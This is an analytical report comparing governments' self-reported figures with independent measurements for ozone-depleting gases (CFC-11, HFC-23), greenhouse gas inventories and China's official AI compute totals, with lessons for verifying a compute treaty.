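Old foam could not easily account for this. Rigby told the earth science magazine Eos that demolishing buildings would not release so much CFC-11. New production would also raise emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside it. Later work found that emissions of both had been higher than expected in eastern China after 2013. In 2018, some Chinese foam makers also admitted to visiting reporters and campaigners that they used CFC-11.

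China carried out inspections in late 2018 and 2019 and announced stricter enforcement. Its inspectors found much less illegal production than atmospheric measurements implied, but emissions fell sharply.

| Thousand tonnes a year | 2008–2012 | 2014–2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 ± 10 | 70 ± 10 | 52 ± 10 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | 15 ± 4 | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

The crackdown probably caused much of the fall in CFC-11 emissions, but perhaps not all of it. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 fell one to two years earlier, which suggests that CFC-11 production was already declining in 2017, before anyone had published the finding.

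China's report of no production was therefore almost certainly false, though Beijing may have believed it. The producers were breaking Chinese law and had strong reason to hide their output from their own government, just as smugglers would hide chips from an official inventory.

### What the air could not show

The Protocol bans production, but the stations detect only emissions, and most of the CFC-11 in a new foam panel stays there for years. NOAA estimated that unreported production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the world's foam and other products. So the scientists could show that somebody had broken the ban but could estimate the amount only within a factor of eight.

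They also never identified the source of the rest of the increase. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the global fall by 2019, so other places probably contributed, though given the uncertainty their share could have been small. Rigby pointed out that nobody monitored India, South America or Africa well enough to tell. Western China was also largely out of range.

### HFC-23 and the reductions that did not appear

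Most of the world's HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for non-stick plastics. Plants produce 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the planet as much as 12,690 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Plants can capture and burn the gas, but this costs money and the owners gain nothing from it.

From 2006 to 2014, rich countries paid some plants in developing countries to burn HFC-23 under a UN carbon-credit scheme that verified the amounts destroyed. The scheme was flawed because a plant could earn more by producing more of the waste gas. *Unchecked*, a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, describes a 2010 request to revise the rules. Even so, reported emissions were close to those estimated from atmospheric measurements, differing by an average of only 700 tonnes a year between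 1995 and 2014.

The payments then stopped. China reported that it had cut its HFC-23 emissions by 45% in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017, and India ordered its producers to burn the gas from October 2016. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* that, if these reports were right, global emissions should have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017, to 2.4 thousand tonnes. Emissions estimated from atmospheric measurements instead reached a record 15.9 ± 0.9 thousand tonnes in 2018.

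The expected fall was somewhat exaggerated because the inventory's starting point was too high. The inventory put 2014 emissions at 20.8 thousand tonnes, but atmospheric measurements indicated 14.5 thousand, probably because some plants had kept burning the gas after the payments ended. Measured from 14.5 thousand tonnes, the expected fall would still have been 83%.

Adam, Western and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* that emissions peaked in 2019 and had fallen to 14.0 ± 0.9 thousand tonnes by 2023. They described this as five times the amount reported in 2021. The gap is larger if one counts only the emissions that governments reported from chemical plants under the Protocol, which were 959 tonnes for 2023, about a fifteenth of the atmospheric estimate.

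### Could the reports be right?

A national figure can be lower than the measured one because it covers fewer sources. Under the Protocol, countries report only emissions from plants that make certain chemicals, but the stations also detect HFC-23 that escapes from some freezers and fire extinguishers, and from factories that use it to etch computer chips.

| | Measured, 2023 (tonnes) | Reported (tonnes) |
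|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 902, for all of China |
| South Korea | 230 ± 20 | 0 |
| Seven countries of north-western Europe | 150 ± 40 | about 20, for 2022 |
| Australia | 25 | 55 |
| North Korea | 10 ± 10 | 8 |

South Korea's reported zero covers only the one plant that must report, which is why it looks false beside the measurements. In its submission to the UN climate convention, the country listed about 184 tonnes for 2022 from refrigeration, fire protection and electronics, which is most of what the station detected. Australia reported more than air measurements indicated. North Korea, whose plutonium declaration was false, reported a figure that fits the measurements.

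A difference in coverage cannot fully explain China's figure. Since 2024, China has allowed its companies to produce a little over 2,300 tonnes of HFC-23 a year for sale. Even if all of that had escaped within the year and within range of the Korean station, it would account for only about half of the 4,700-tonne gap.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) adds up global HFC-23 emissions from every source the treaty's technical experts know of. The total, including reported emissions, is 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes a year, while measured emissions are about 14,000 tonnes. Other chemicals also turn into HFC-23 in the air, but this adds at most 215 tonnes.

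Hidden HCFC-22 factories are another possibility. At 3 tonnes of HFC-23 per 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, they would have had to make over 400,000 tonnes in 2017 to fill the gap, more than 40% of the reported world total. (Stanley and colleagues give 4,250%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) An industry of that size would be hard to hide. Stanley and colleagues also calculated that if China had really made its cuts, developed countries' emissions would have had to rise by 780% in two years, or India's by 690%.

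The timing is the best evidence that plants destroyed less than they reported. The gap grew from almost nothing in 2014 to about 15 thousand tonnes in 2019, while the amount that developing countries reported destroying rose by more than 15 thousand tonnes. If an unknown source caused the gap, it would have had to appear in the same years and grow at about the same pace.

By 2023 the world was emitting about half as much HFC-23 as it would have if every HCFC-22 plant had released all of this waste gas, but governments' reports implied that the plants had destroyed about 96% of it.

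Part of the shortfall may be careless measurement. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel described an operator who tests the main vent four times a year, each time when the gas happens to be going to the incinerator. That operator could report zero emissions without lying. HFC-23 also leaves the plants dissolved in the hydrochloric acid they sell. If none of it were removed first, this could release about 700 tonnes a year worldwide. Such releases could make a reported zero wrong, but they are small next to a gap of over 10,000 tonnes. The panel concluded that "a question arises about the completeness of the data" that governments report.

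### China's account

China made 79% of the HFC-23 that countries reported generating in 2023, about 19,200 tonnes. It reported that its plants released about 5% of that amount, but atmospheric measurements show that eastern China alone released the equivalent of 29%.

| Thousand tonnes | Eastern China, from the air | All of China, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.0 ± 0.7 | 0.05 |
| 2021 | 4.6 ± 0.5 | 1.09 |
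| 2022 | 4.9 ± 0.7 | 0.64 |
| 2023 | 5.6 ± 0.7 | 0.90 |

The reported figure rose more than twentyfold between 2020 and 2021, while emissions measured in the atmosphere fell. The reported increase probably came from a change in the counting method.

China has strict rules on HFC-23. It banned the direct release of the gas from production on 15 September 2021, the day its ratification of the Kigali Amendment took effect, according to IGSD (2024), an environmental policy group in Washington. IGSD's *China Takes Steps to Address HFC-23 Emissions* reports that a plant must pause production if its destruction and storage equipment fails, and that the environment ministry may carry out inspections.

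China's HFC-23 figures for 2021 to 2024 predate a common accounting method. In FECO's *China's work progress on HFC-23 emission control*, a presentation from an office of the environment ministry, officials said they would issue a guide to measuring and reporting the gas and start monitoring the air in 2022. The ministry issued its accounting standard in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. China may therefore have passed on bad numbers from its 23 plants without inventing any. The reports for 2026 will be a better test, because a low figure will be harder to excuse with the standard in force.

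China is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Scientists could trace only 43% of the world's HFC-23 emissions in 2023 to any region, leaving about 8,000 tonnes untraced. The United States, India, Russia, Mexico and Argentina had no recent regional estimates, but together they reported generating only about 1,700 tonnes. The rest must have come from parts of China beyond the station's range, from plants that generate more than governments report, or from sources nobody has identified.

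### Why one gap closed and the other did not

The CFC-11 producers were operating illegally and foam makers could buy legal substitutes, so the Chinese government gave up little by shutting the producers down. HFC-23 comes from large licensed plants that make a product the country needs, and the government has published its own figures for them. Accepting the scientists' estimate would mean admitting that those figures were wrong. A declaration of AI compute would be more like the HFC-23 case, because most chips belong to large companies that governments favor.

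Any new production of CFC-11 broke the Protocol's ban, but a plant that releases HFC-23 can argue that it destroyed as much as was practicable, which is all the Protocol requires. Atmospheric measurements can show that a region's reported total is wrong, but someone has to visit a plant to find out whether its incinerator is running, and under the treaty only the operator and the national authorities can do that.

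Some pressure seems to have worked, since global emissions of HFC-23 fell by about 16% between 2018–2019 and 2023, mostly in eastern China. But emissions stayed roughly level from 2022 to 2024, and the gap was still unexplained in late 2026, nearly seven years after Stanley and colleagues published their findings.

The treaty's members discussed it again in Kigali in November 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged countries to voluntarily share emissions estimates based on air measurements and asked the scientists for further analysis. They also discussed new monitoring stations in regions that existing stations do not cover, mostly in the global South, but could not agree on arrangements for the host countries.

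## Carbon dioxide and methane inventories

HFC-23 comes mostly from a limited number of chemical plants, so a government could in principle meter nearly every source. Carbon dioxide and methane come from power stations, cars, cattle, rice fields, coal seams and leaking pipes, and nobody could meter them all. A national greenhouse gas inventory, the account of emissions that a government sends to the UN climate convention, is therefore mostly calculated, and it can be badly wrong even if everyone who worked on it was honest.

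China has raised its figure for the coal it burned in 2012 by about 600 million tonnes. Recent satellite studies suggest that many countries report far too little methane and many others report too much.

### How governments calculate emissions

An inventory multiplies an activity, such as the tonnes of coal burned or the number of cattle kept, by an emission factor, which is the amount of gas that each unit of the activity releases. Zheng, Shan and colleagues, in *How modifications of China's energy data affect carbon mitigation targets*, break the factor for coal into its parts. In simplified form:

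emissions = tonnes burned × heat per tonne × carbon per unit of heat × share of carbon burned × 44/12

The last term converts the mass of carbon into the mass of carbon dioxide, since a carbon dioxide molecule weighs 44 units and the carbon in it weighs 12. Suppose a country burns a million tonnes of coal and assumes that each tonne gives 21 gigajoules of heat, that each gigajoule comes with 26 kilograms of carbon, and that 92% of the carbon burns. That makes about 502,000 tonnes of burned carbon, or 1.84 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the coal really gives only 19 gigajoules per tonne, the correct figure is 1.67 million tonnes, so the country has reported about 10% too much even though it counted its coal correctly.

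Governments that have not measured their own emission factors can use default values from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Some defaults are far off. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global Methane Tracker 2026*, gas cooking stoves in Latin America emitted 6 to 19 times as much methane as the default.

Measurements of the air are of little help in checking how much carbon dioxide a country emits from fuel. Plants and soils also absorb and release the gas, and researchers usually separate their effect from that of fuel by assuming that the fuel figures are right. Deng, Ciais and colleagues (2025) did this in *Global greenhouse gas reconciliation 2022*, when they compared national inventories with atmospheric inversions, the method that traced CFC-11 to eastern China. Outsiders who want to check a country's emissions from coal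 therefore depend largely on its energy statistics.

### China's missing coal

For years China's provinces together reported burning far more coal than the national statistics showed. The gap for 2012 was 800 million tonnes, according to Dialogue Earth's *China's coal consumption and CO2 emissions* (2016), an article by a researcher at the Norwegian climate institute CICERO. The provinces also regularly reported receiving a few hundred million tonnes more coal from one another than they reported sending.

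China's National Bureau of Statistics gets regular reports only from larger firms and estimates the rest from samples. Every five years it runs an economic census that in principle covers every company. After the census for 2013, the bureau raised its figure for coal burned in 2012 from about 3.5 to 4.1 billion tonnes, according to Dialogue Earth's *China's coal conundrum* (2015). The provinces' original figures added up to about 4.3 billion tonnes, so the revision cut the gap between the national and provincial totals from 800 million tonnes to roughly 200 million. Double counting may explain some of the remaining gap, since a company with plants in several provinces could appear in more than one province's figures.

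The provinces' higher total was less reliable than the national one for GDP, but much closer to the truth for coal, if the census was right. A mismatch between local and national totals therefore shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. If a country's provinces reported more AI chips than its central government did, outsiders could not assume that the provinces had exaggerated.

*China's coal conundrum* considers poor data collection a more likely explanation for the underreported coal than deliberate concealment by Beijing. The same revision raised the figure for renewable and other non-fossil energy by an even larger percentage, and a government trying to look green had little reason to hide its wind and hydroelectric power. The paper suspects that the unreported coal involved small steel mills and coal mines built without official approval, whose owners had reason not to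 report. *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015), from the US government's Energy Information Administration (EIA), also points to known weaknesses in the data, including the mismatch between national and provincial figures.

However, the bureau did not explain how it calculated the revision. It may have had better data, or it may have adjusted its method until the numbers matched. This was also the third upward revision in ten years, which suggests that China's system tended to undercount.

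The revision both hurt and helped the government, so its interests do not settle the question. China had promised to cut its emissions per unit of GDP by 40% to 45% between 2005 and 2020. The revision raised energy use by 4% for 2005 but by 11% for 2012, which made China's progress look smaller. Zheng and colleagues estimated that it might delay China's targets by two years. But higher emissions in 2005 allow higher emissions later under the same percentage cut. They estimated that China could emit an extra 23 to 31 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2015 and 2035.

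Revisions can change whether emissions appear to be rising or falling. In early 2015, preliminary statistics showed that China's coal use had fallen by 2.9% in 2014, and the IEA estimated that the country's energy-related emissions had fallen by 1.5%. After the statistics had been revised several times, the CICERO researcher calculated that these emissions had risen by 0.5%.

Also in 2015, a study by Liu and colleagues, based on surveys of Chinese coal mines, found that the coal contained less carbon per tonne than the default factors assumed. According to Zheng and colleagues, the study concluded that international databases had overestimated China's 2013 emissions by up to 14%. China had counted too few tonnes of coal, while foreign analysts had assumed too much carbon in each tonne, and the two errors partly canceled out.

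### Checking methane reports from space

Scientists can test methane reports more directly than carbon dioxide reports. They still have to separate human emissions from natural ones, because wetlands also emit methane, and this is difficult in countries such as Brazil.

Deng and colleagues compared national reports with nine inversions covering years up to 2020. Some inversions used ground stations and others used GOSAT, a Japanese satellite. A Harvard-led team estimated human-caused methane emissions in 161 countries in 2023 using TROPOMI, a European satellite instrument that covers the whole world every day. The Salata Institute's *Worldwide inference of national methane emissions by inversion of satellite observations* (2025) summarizes the results. The team put the world total at 375 million tonnes, 15% more than the 326 million in national reports. Its estimates were 32% above the reports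 for oil and gas but 24% below them for coal.

| Country | Deng and colleagues, 2010s | Salata Institute, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| India | More than 50% above its reports | One of the largest upward corrections |
| United States | About 10% below | One of the largest upward corrections; oil and gas 55% above |
| Russia | About the same | One of the largest downward corrections |
| China | Stations 7% above, satellite 11% below | Coal 34% below; oil, gas and rice above |

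Both studies indicate that India reports too little. Deng and colleagues found a similar gap for Pakistan and good agreement for Mexico. The Harvard-led team also made large upward corrections for Venezuela and Turkmenistan, and estimated methane from Bangladesh's rice fields at seven times the reported amount. It found that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had overreported methane from waste by a factor of about three.

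The studies disagree about the United States and Russia, perhaps partly because their inversions used different prior estimates. Deng and colleagues started from an independent database, EDGAR, which gave a lower figure for American fossil fuel emissions than another available inventory. The Harvard-led team started from the governments' own reports, so an inaccurate report would appear correct where its satellite provided little data. For this reason, the team could not correct Indonesia's low figure for coal methane.

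MethaneSAT, a satellite launched in 2024 by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, measured methane from 45 regions that produce half the world's onshore oil and gas before it failed about a year later. The group's 2026 assessment put emissions 50% above those in EDGAR and the US government's inventory. In regions where gas supplied at least a fifth of the energy produced, emissions were three times the inventory figure, but in regions that produced mainly oil they were 30% lower.

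Outside the United States, this comparison tested EDGAR, not the governments' reports. *Satellite-derived methane emissions reveal persistent gaps in global oil and gas*, by Omara, Williams and colleagues, used the governments' reports for 34 regions. The reported data were for 2020, so the researchers scaled them up in line with production, which raised the reported total by about 25%. Without this adjustment, they would have mistaken four years of growth for under-reporting.

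The IEA estimates a larger gap. Its 2025 tracker put global energy-related methane emissions about 80% above national reports, with the smallest gap in Europe, according to a passage quoted in Nucleation Capital's *IEA's Global Methane Tracker 2025*. This is hard to reconcile with the Harvard-led results for oil, gas and coal, although differences in coverage, such as methane from wood stoves, may explain part of the difference.

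The IEA also calculates most of its figures by multiplying production by an emissions rate. It lists Russia, Venezuela and Indonesia, three of the ten largest emitters from fossil fuels, as having no measured data, so it applies rates from elsewhere. Its 2026 estimates agree closely with MethaneSAT's for ten countries, but this is only partly independent confirmation, because the agency had adjusted its figures for about half of those countries to fit the satellite's data.

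### China's coal mines

China's methane figures show that a total can be about right while its parts are wrong. *Observed changes in China's methane emissions linked to policy drivers* used satellite and ground measurements to estimate human-caused emissions at 50 million tonnes a year for 2010 to 2017, close to the 54 million that China reported for 2014. But the Harvard-led team found that China's reports were too high for coal and too low for rice, oil and gas.

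Estimates of China's coal methane emissions conflict. China has reported 21 million tonnes, the IEA estimates 22 million, and the Harvard-led team estimates 14 million. A separate mine-by-mine estimate of 21.4 million supports China's report, although that method also depends on emission factors. Most of the difference is in the Shanxi region, and satellite measurements are often less reliable over mountainous land.

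China's shift toward surface mining could explain why it might report too much coal methane. Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Satellite-based emissions estimate indicates progress toward China's methane mitigation goals* (2026) that coal methane rose by only 0.8% a year between 2019 and 2024, while coal production grew by 4.1% a year. Surface mines, which release less methane than underground ones, increased their share of output from 17% to 25% between 2019 and 2023. An inventory that kept using an older emission factor would therefore be too high.

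Outside estimates have also needed correction. The latest version of EDGAR lowered its estimate of China's methane emissions by an average of 15.9 million tonnes a year compared with an earlier version, mainly because its compilers changed their methods. Anyone who had used the earlier version to accuse China of under-reporting would have been relying on an overestimate. China has fewer than ten ground stations that measure methane, so researchers have few local measurements to help settle such disagreements.

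### Telling false reports from poor measurement

Errors in national methane reports lean toward under-reporting, especially for oil and gas, but deliberate understatement would not explain why many countries reported too much. The Harvard-led estimates were more than 50% above the official total for 44 countries, but at least 23% below it for another quarter of the countries.

Some governments also understate how much carbon their land absorbs, which makes their net emissions look higher. Deng and colleagues estimated that Russia's managed land took up about 480 million tonnes of carbon a year in the 2010s, while Russia reported 180 million. Canada reported that its land was a small source of carbon, but measurements suggested it was a large sink. Part of Canada's gap comes from its definition, which leaves out both forest fires and the regrowth that follows them.

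Poor measurement can also explain much of the under-reporting of methane from oil and gas. Methane leaks are very uneven. In one study cited by the IEA, inspectors found no emissions at more than half the sites they visited, and a tenth of the sources produced about 90% of the methane. An emission factor based on a small sample of wells will probably miss the worst leaks. MethaneSAT measurements showed that, in parts of eight American basins, areas with less than 7% of production released 40% of the emissions.

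The trend in a gap over time is a better clue to deliberate misreporting than its size. A wrong emission factor applied every year should produce a fairly steady percentage error. A gap that opens as a government reports cuts is more suspicious, as happened with HFC-23. American reports showed methane emissions slowly declining, while both kinds of inversion showed them roughly steady. In the European Union, inversions based on ground stations were 8% above reported emissions in the 2000s and 15% above in the 2010s. But honest officials could produce the same pattern by assuming that new equipment or rules worked better than they did.

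Small gaps between declared and measured methane emissions prove little because the measurements are uncertain. When researchers released known amounts of methane to compare satellites, aircraft, drones and ground instruments, the results differed by up to a factor of ten, according to the IEA's *Recent insights from methane emissions studies*.

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries now submit "biennial transparency reports" in a common format. Developing countries used to report irregularly. Iran, for example, had given methane figures for only three years by early 2023. Deng, Ciais and colleagues (2026) note in *National greenhouse gas budgets reconciliation 2025* that, with the first of the new reports, most developing countries have an official year-by-year series, which will make suspicious trends easier to spot.

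Expert teams review these reports, but the agreement requires the process to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". Reviewers can ask why a government chose a factor or left out a source. They have no right to inspect a mine or gas field, or to demand the company records behind a figure, as Eurostat can with some government accounts. Comparing an inventory with measurements of the air is optional, and only a few countries, including Switzerland, Britain, New Zealand and Australia, have done so in their reports. Reviewers can therefore correct poor methods, but they would probably not expose a government that applied the right methods to false data.

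Evidence from outside the reviews may make it harder for governments to plead ignorance about errors in their inventories. According to the IEA, researchers who combined satellite data with Colombia's national inventory found that the inventory understated energy emissions. Since 2022, a UN system has alerted governments to large methane leaks detected by satellite. A government that receives such an alert and still leaves the leak out of its inventory can no longer blame poor measurement.

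## National compute figures published today

Like a greenhouse gas inventory, a national total of AI compute is mostly calculated, by multiplying the number of machines of each kind by their speed and adding up the results. China publishes such a total several times a year, which its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) calls "intelligent computing power".

China's official total for the end of 2025 works out to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to the most detailed independent estimate of the AI chips inside China. But MIIT does not explain how it calculates this figure, which doubled in the second half of 2025. That increase is hard to explain by new chips alone. The United States and the European Union publish no comparable total.

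### China's official series

China's intelligent computing capacity was 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, according to *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025). CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives 1,882 EFLOPS for March 2026. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026) gives 2,592 EFLOPS for September 2026, up 146% in a year, which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. MIIT's plan for 2026 to 2030 sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS.

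| End of | Official total (EFLOPS) | Added in the quarter | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | | 0.8 |
| June 2025 | 788 | 40 | 0.8 |
| September 2025 | 1,054 (implied) | 266 | 1.1 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 536 | 1.6 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 | 2.2 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 | 2.6 |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | | 9.9 |

The last column depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Xinhua (2026) labels the June 2026 figure FP16. At the H100's FP16 speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, the conversion is:

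2,185 × 10^18 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 2.2 million

China has many more physical chips than this figure, because most of them are slower than an H100. Huawei's Ascend 910B counts as about a third of an H100. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as 15%.

### What the total counts

The clearest account of how Chinese officials have measured compute is CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2022). CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank under MIIT. It published two totals for 2021. The larger, 202 EFLOPS, was for "computing devices", and CAICT calculated most of it from sales:

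device compute = sum over the last six years of (servers shipped × average speed of a server that year)

The shipment figures came from the market research firms IDC and Gartner. The shipment method counts a server for six years, whether its owner has installed it, left it in a warehouse or scrapped it. The smaller total, 140 EFLOPS, was the sum of the compute in data centers. So CAICT's figure for the same country and year could differ by 44% depending on whether it counted servers shipped or compute in data centers.

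Precision made an even larger difference. CAICT converted its device figures to FP32. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), MIIT put the country's total compute at 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent compute. Three months later, MIIT's figure for intelligent compute was 748 EFLOPS. Nobody could have installed that many chips in a quarter, so the ministry had almost certainly switched from FP32 to FP16. AI chips typically run 8 to 16 times faster at FP16. Multiplying 90 by 8 gives 720, close to the 725 EFLOPS that IDC and the server maker Inspur estimated for 2024, as Gu reported.

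The switch also makes comparisons with old targets misleading. MIIT's 2023 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* set a 2025 target of more than 300 EFLOPS in total, 35% of it (about 105 EFLOPS) intelligent compute. The 1,590 EFLOPS announced for 2025 is about fifteen times that intelligent compute target, mostly because the unit changed.

It is unclear whether the current series counts servers shipped or machines installed in data centers. In its five-year plan, MIIT explains which companies its revenue and investment figures cover, but includes no such note for compute. Officials usually announce the total alongside the number of data center racks in operation, which suggests they count installed machines. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026) reported that 71.4%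 of rack capacity was in use in June 2026. That figure measures how full the data centers were, not how many of their chips were working.

MIIT probably relies on operators' reports for much of its national compute total. A state platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities at the end of 2025 but could assign work to only 110 EFLOPS, about 7% of that total. The five-year plan calls for more automated monitoring.

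The growth in late 2025 is a further reason for caution. The total rose by 802 EFLOPS in six months, equivalent to about 810,000 H100s. Aqib Zakaria, who counted China's AI chips for the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated that Chinese chipmakers had only ever sold about 904,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's legal sales to China had largely stopped by late 2025. Operators may have installed chips they had bought earlier, but the ministry may also have begun counting machines it had previously missed.

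### Why the Top500 is a poor comparison

The Top500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers. *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, an article in The Star, reported that MIIT's figure of 1,882 EFLOPS was more than 6,000 times the Chinese compute on the list. It said some experts saw the difference as a possible "dark pool" of hidden machines, but acknowledged that the two figures are not directly comparable.

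The Top500 measures how fast a single machine solves a large set of equations at FP64, which is much slower than FP16. The Star estimated that 1,882 EFLOPS would be between 120 and 230 EFLOPS in the list's format. This is probably still too high, because The Star divided the total by 8 to 16, the usual ratio between FP16 and FP32. An H100 is about 29 times slower at FP64 than at FP16. At that ratio, the total would be about 65 EFLOPS, and many AI chips slow down even more.

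The list also leaves out most AI data centers, since their owners don't need to enter them. According to the list's co-founder Jack Dongarra, China has stopped submitting its most advanced supercomputers, but American companies would look just as secretive if judged by their submissions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 5,000 EFLOPS at FP16. El Capitan, the American supercomputer at the top of the list, scores about 1.8 EFLOPS.

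Mixing the two scales can produce large errors. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* equated a Chinese target of more than 200 EFLOPS with the capacity of El Capitan, which is less than a hundredth of that on the Top500's measure.

### Independent estimates of China's chips

Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up chips by where they came from, using company filings, outside sales estimates, and simulations for the parts nobody reports. Most of its data run to the end of 2025.

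| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Inside China | about 1.8 million | |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The fairest comparison is between the official total of 1.6 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 and the 1.8 million that Zakaria counts inside China. His full count of 2.8 million exceeds even the official 2.2 million for June 2026 because it includes about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad, which a total for China's territory would not normally cover. He measured speed at 8 bits instead of 16, but this matters little because the Nvidia and Huawei chips that dominate his count run about twice as fast at 8 bits,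 as the H100 does.

Epoch AI's figures are similar. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. *Geopolitics of AI*, also from Epoch AI, describes this as "roughly a third of China's total compute", which implies a total of about 2 million. Epoch AI has also estimated that Chinese customers own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or about a million H100-equivalents. That figure is lower because it leaves out smuggled chips and every Chinese maker except Huawei.

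The official figure is 10% to 20% below the independent ones, possibly because owners of smuggled chips do not report them, or because some chips were in warehouses or at military sites. The gap may not be real, since the uncertainty about smuggling alone is several times larger. MIIT may also count older and smaller chips that Zakaria left out, which would hide other omissions. Even so, the independent estimates do not depend on MIIT's total, and nothing in them suggests that it is several times too high.

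There seems to be no such count for late 2026, when the official total had reached 2.6 million. In October Epoch AI began publishing estimates of national shares based on customs records. These should help with chips that cross borders openly, but not with chips China makes itself.

### How outside estimates go wrong

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million, but he started from the work that Chinese AI systems do. He estimated that answering users' requests and similar work keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. Since such chips are busy only about 55% of the time, that work required about 431,000 of them. He added 128,000 for training and assumed that the total, about 558,000, was 20% of all the chips China had.

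The 20% is a rough guess. At 10% the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The match is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, even though the two writers did not compare figures until they had finished.

The calculation also appears to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment. In that case he should have divided the number of chips in use by 20%, not the 558,000 that are installed and partly idle. His training estimate averages about 34,000 chips over the year, which implies about 271,000 in use in total. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half his published figure.

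Outside estimates of individual companies' compute have also been wrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations. About 12,000 H100s running at full speed could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days.

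Only Anthropic has the records, so outsiders cannot easily check this. But an overestimate would be unsurprising if analysts had inferred training runs from the number of chips a company could use. American analysts may have overestimated the Soviet chemical stockpile by similarly working from what the factories could produce. Corvino went further and added 50% to the training time disclosed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, because he thought Chinese developers had reasons to understate it. Using such a figure as evidence that DeepSeek under-reported would be circular, because the figure already assumes under-reporting.

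A country's chip stock should be easier to estimate than a training run, because the largest chipmakers publish their sales, but smuggling still makes it difficult. One news report about a smuggling case led Zakaria to raise his estimate of the chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

### Subsidies and idle chips

Chinese local governments have reasons to announce large compute totals, much as they had reasons to inflate GDP. CAICT, for example, ranks the provinces by compute. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 65.51 EFLOPS of intelligent compute at the end of 2025 but does not state the precision. This would be about 4% of the national total at FP16, which seems modest for a leading province, but could be a third at FP32, which seems far too much. Until the provinces state the precision, nobody can usefully add up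 their compute figures, as Chen and colleagues did with provincial GDP.

Money, as well as prestige, can be a reason to overstate compute. Zhang and Xu (2026) describe subsidies for computing and electricity in Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze. Shaanxi province built 22 large data centers, partly in the hope that Beijing would make it a national computing hub. Since November 2025, some data centers that use Chinese chips have been able to get up to half off their electricity bills, which could tempt operators to exaggerate how many of these chips they run.

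Local governments have also built more computing capacity than customers wanted. In the first half of 2024, customers used only about a third of the chip time that China's AI data centers offered, according to Chinese technology press figures cited by ChinaTalk. The Strategist reported use as low as 20% to 30% at some western sites. Beijing has told cities not to build new large data centers while use of their existing ones is below 50%, and Xi Jinping has publicly questioned whether every province needs to develop AI and computing power. In November 2025, CAICT researchers wrote that use still varied widely, and singled out facilities that local governments had built.

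Idle chips belong in the official total, because their owners could switch them on. But it is easier to declare chips that don't exist if they are supposedly idle, since no customer would notice that they were missing. Some companies have also described 10,000 chips spread over several sites as a single cluster, which an Alibaba Cloud researcher called a "fake" cluster. The chips exist, but they cannot train one large model together. MIIT's count of 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each is more useful than a list of companies' holdings would be, although it does not show whether the chips in each facility work together.

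MIIT sets the national target and also measures progress toward it, so it too has an interest in a high figure. The pressure to report one is probably mild for now, because if China kept adding 407 EFLOPS a quarter, as it did in the summer of 2026, it would reach about 9,500 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, just short of the target.

A treaty that capped compute would reverse these incentives, and a government could sharply cut its reported total without hiding any chips. For example, stating the September 2026 figure at FP32 would reduce it from 2,592 EFLOPS to between about 160 and 325.

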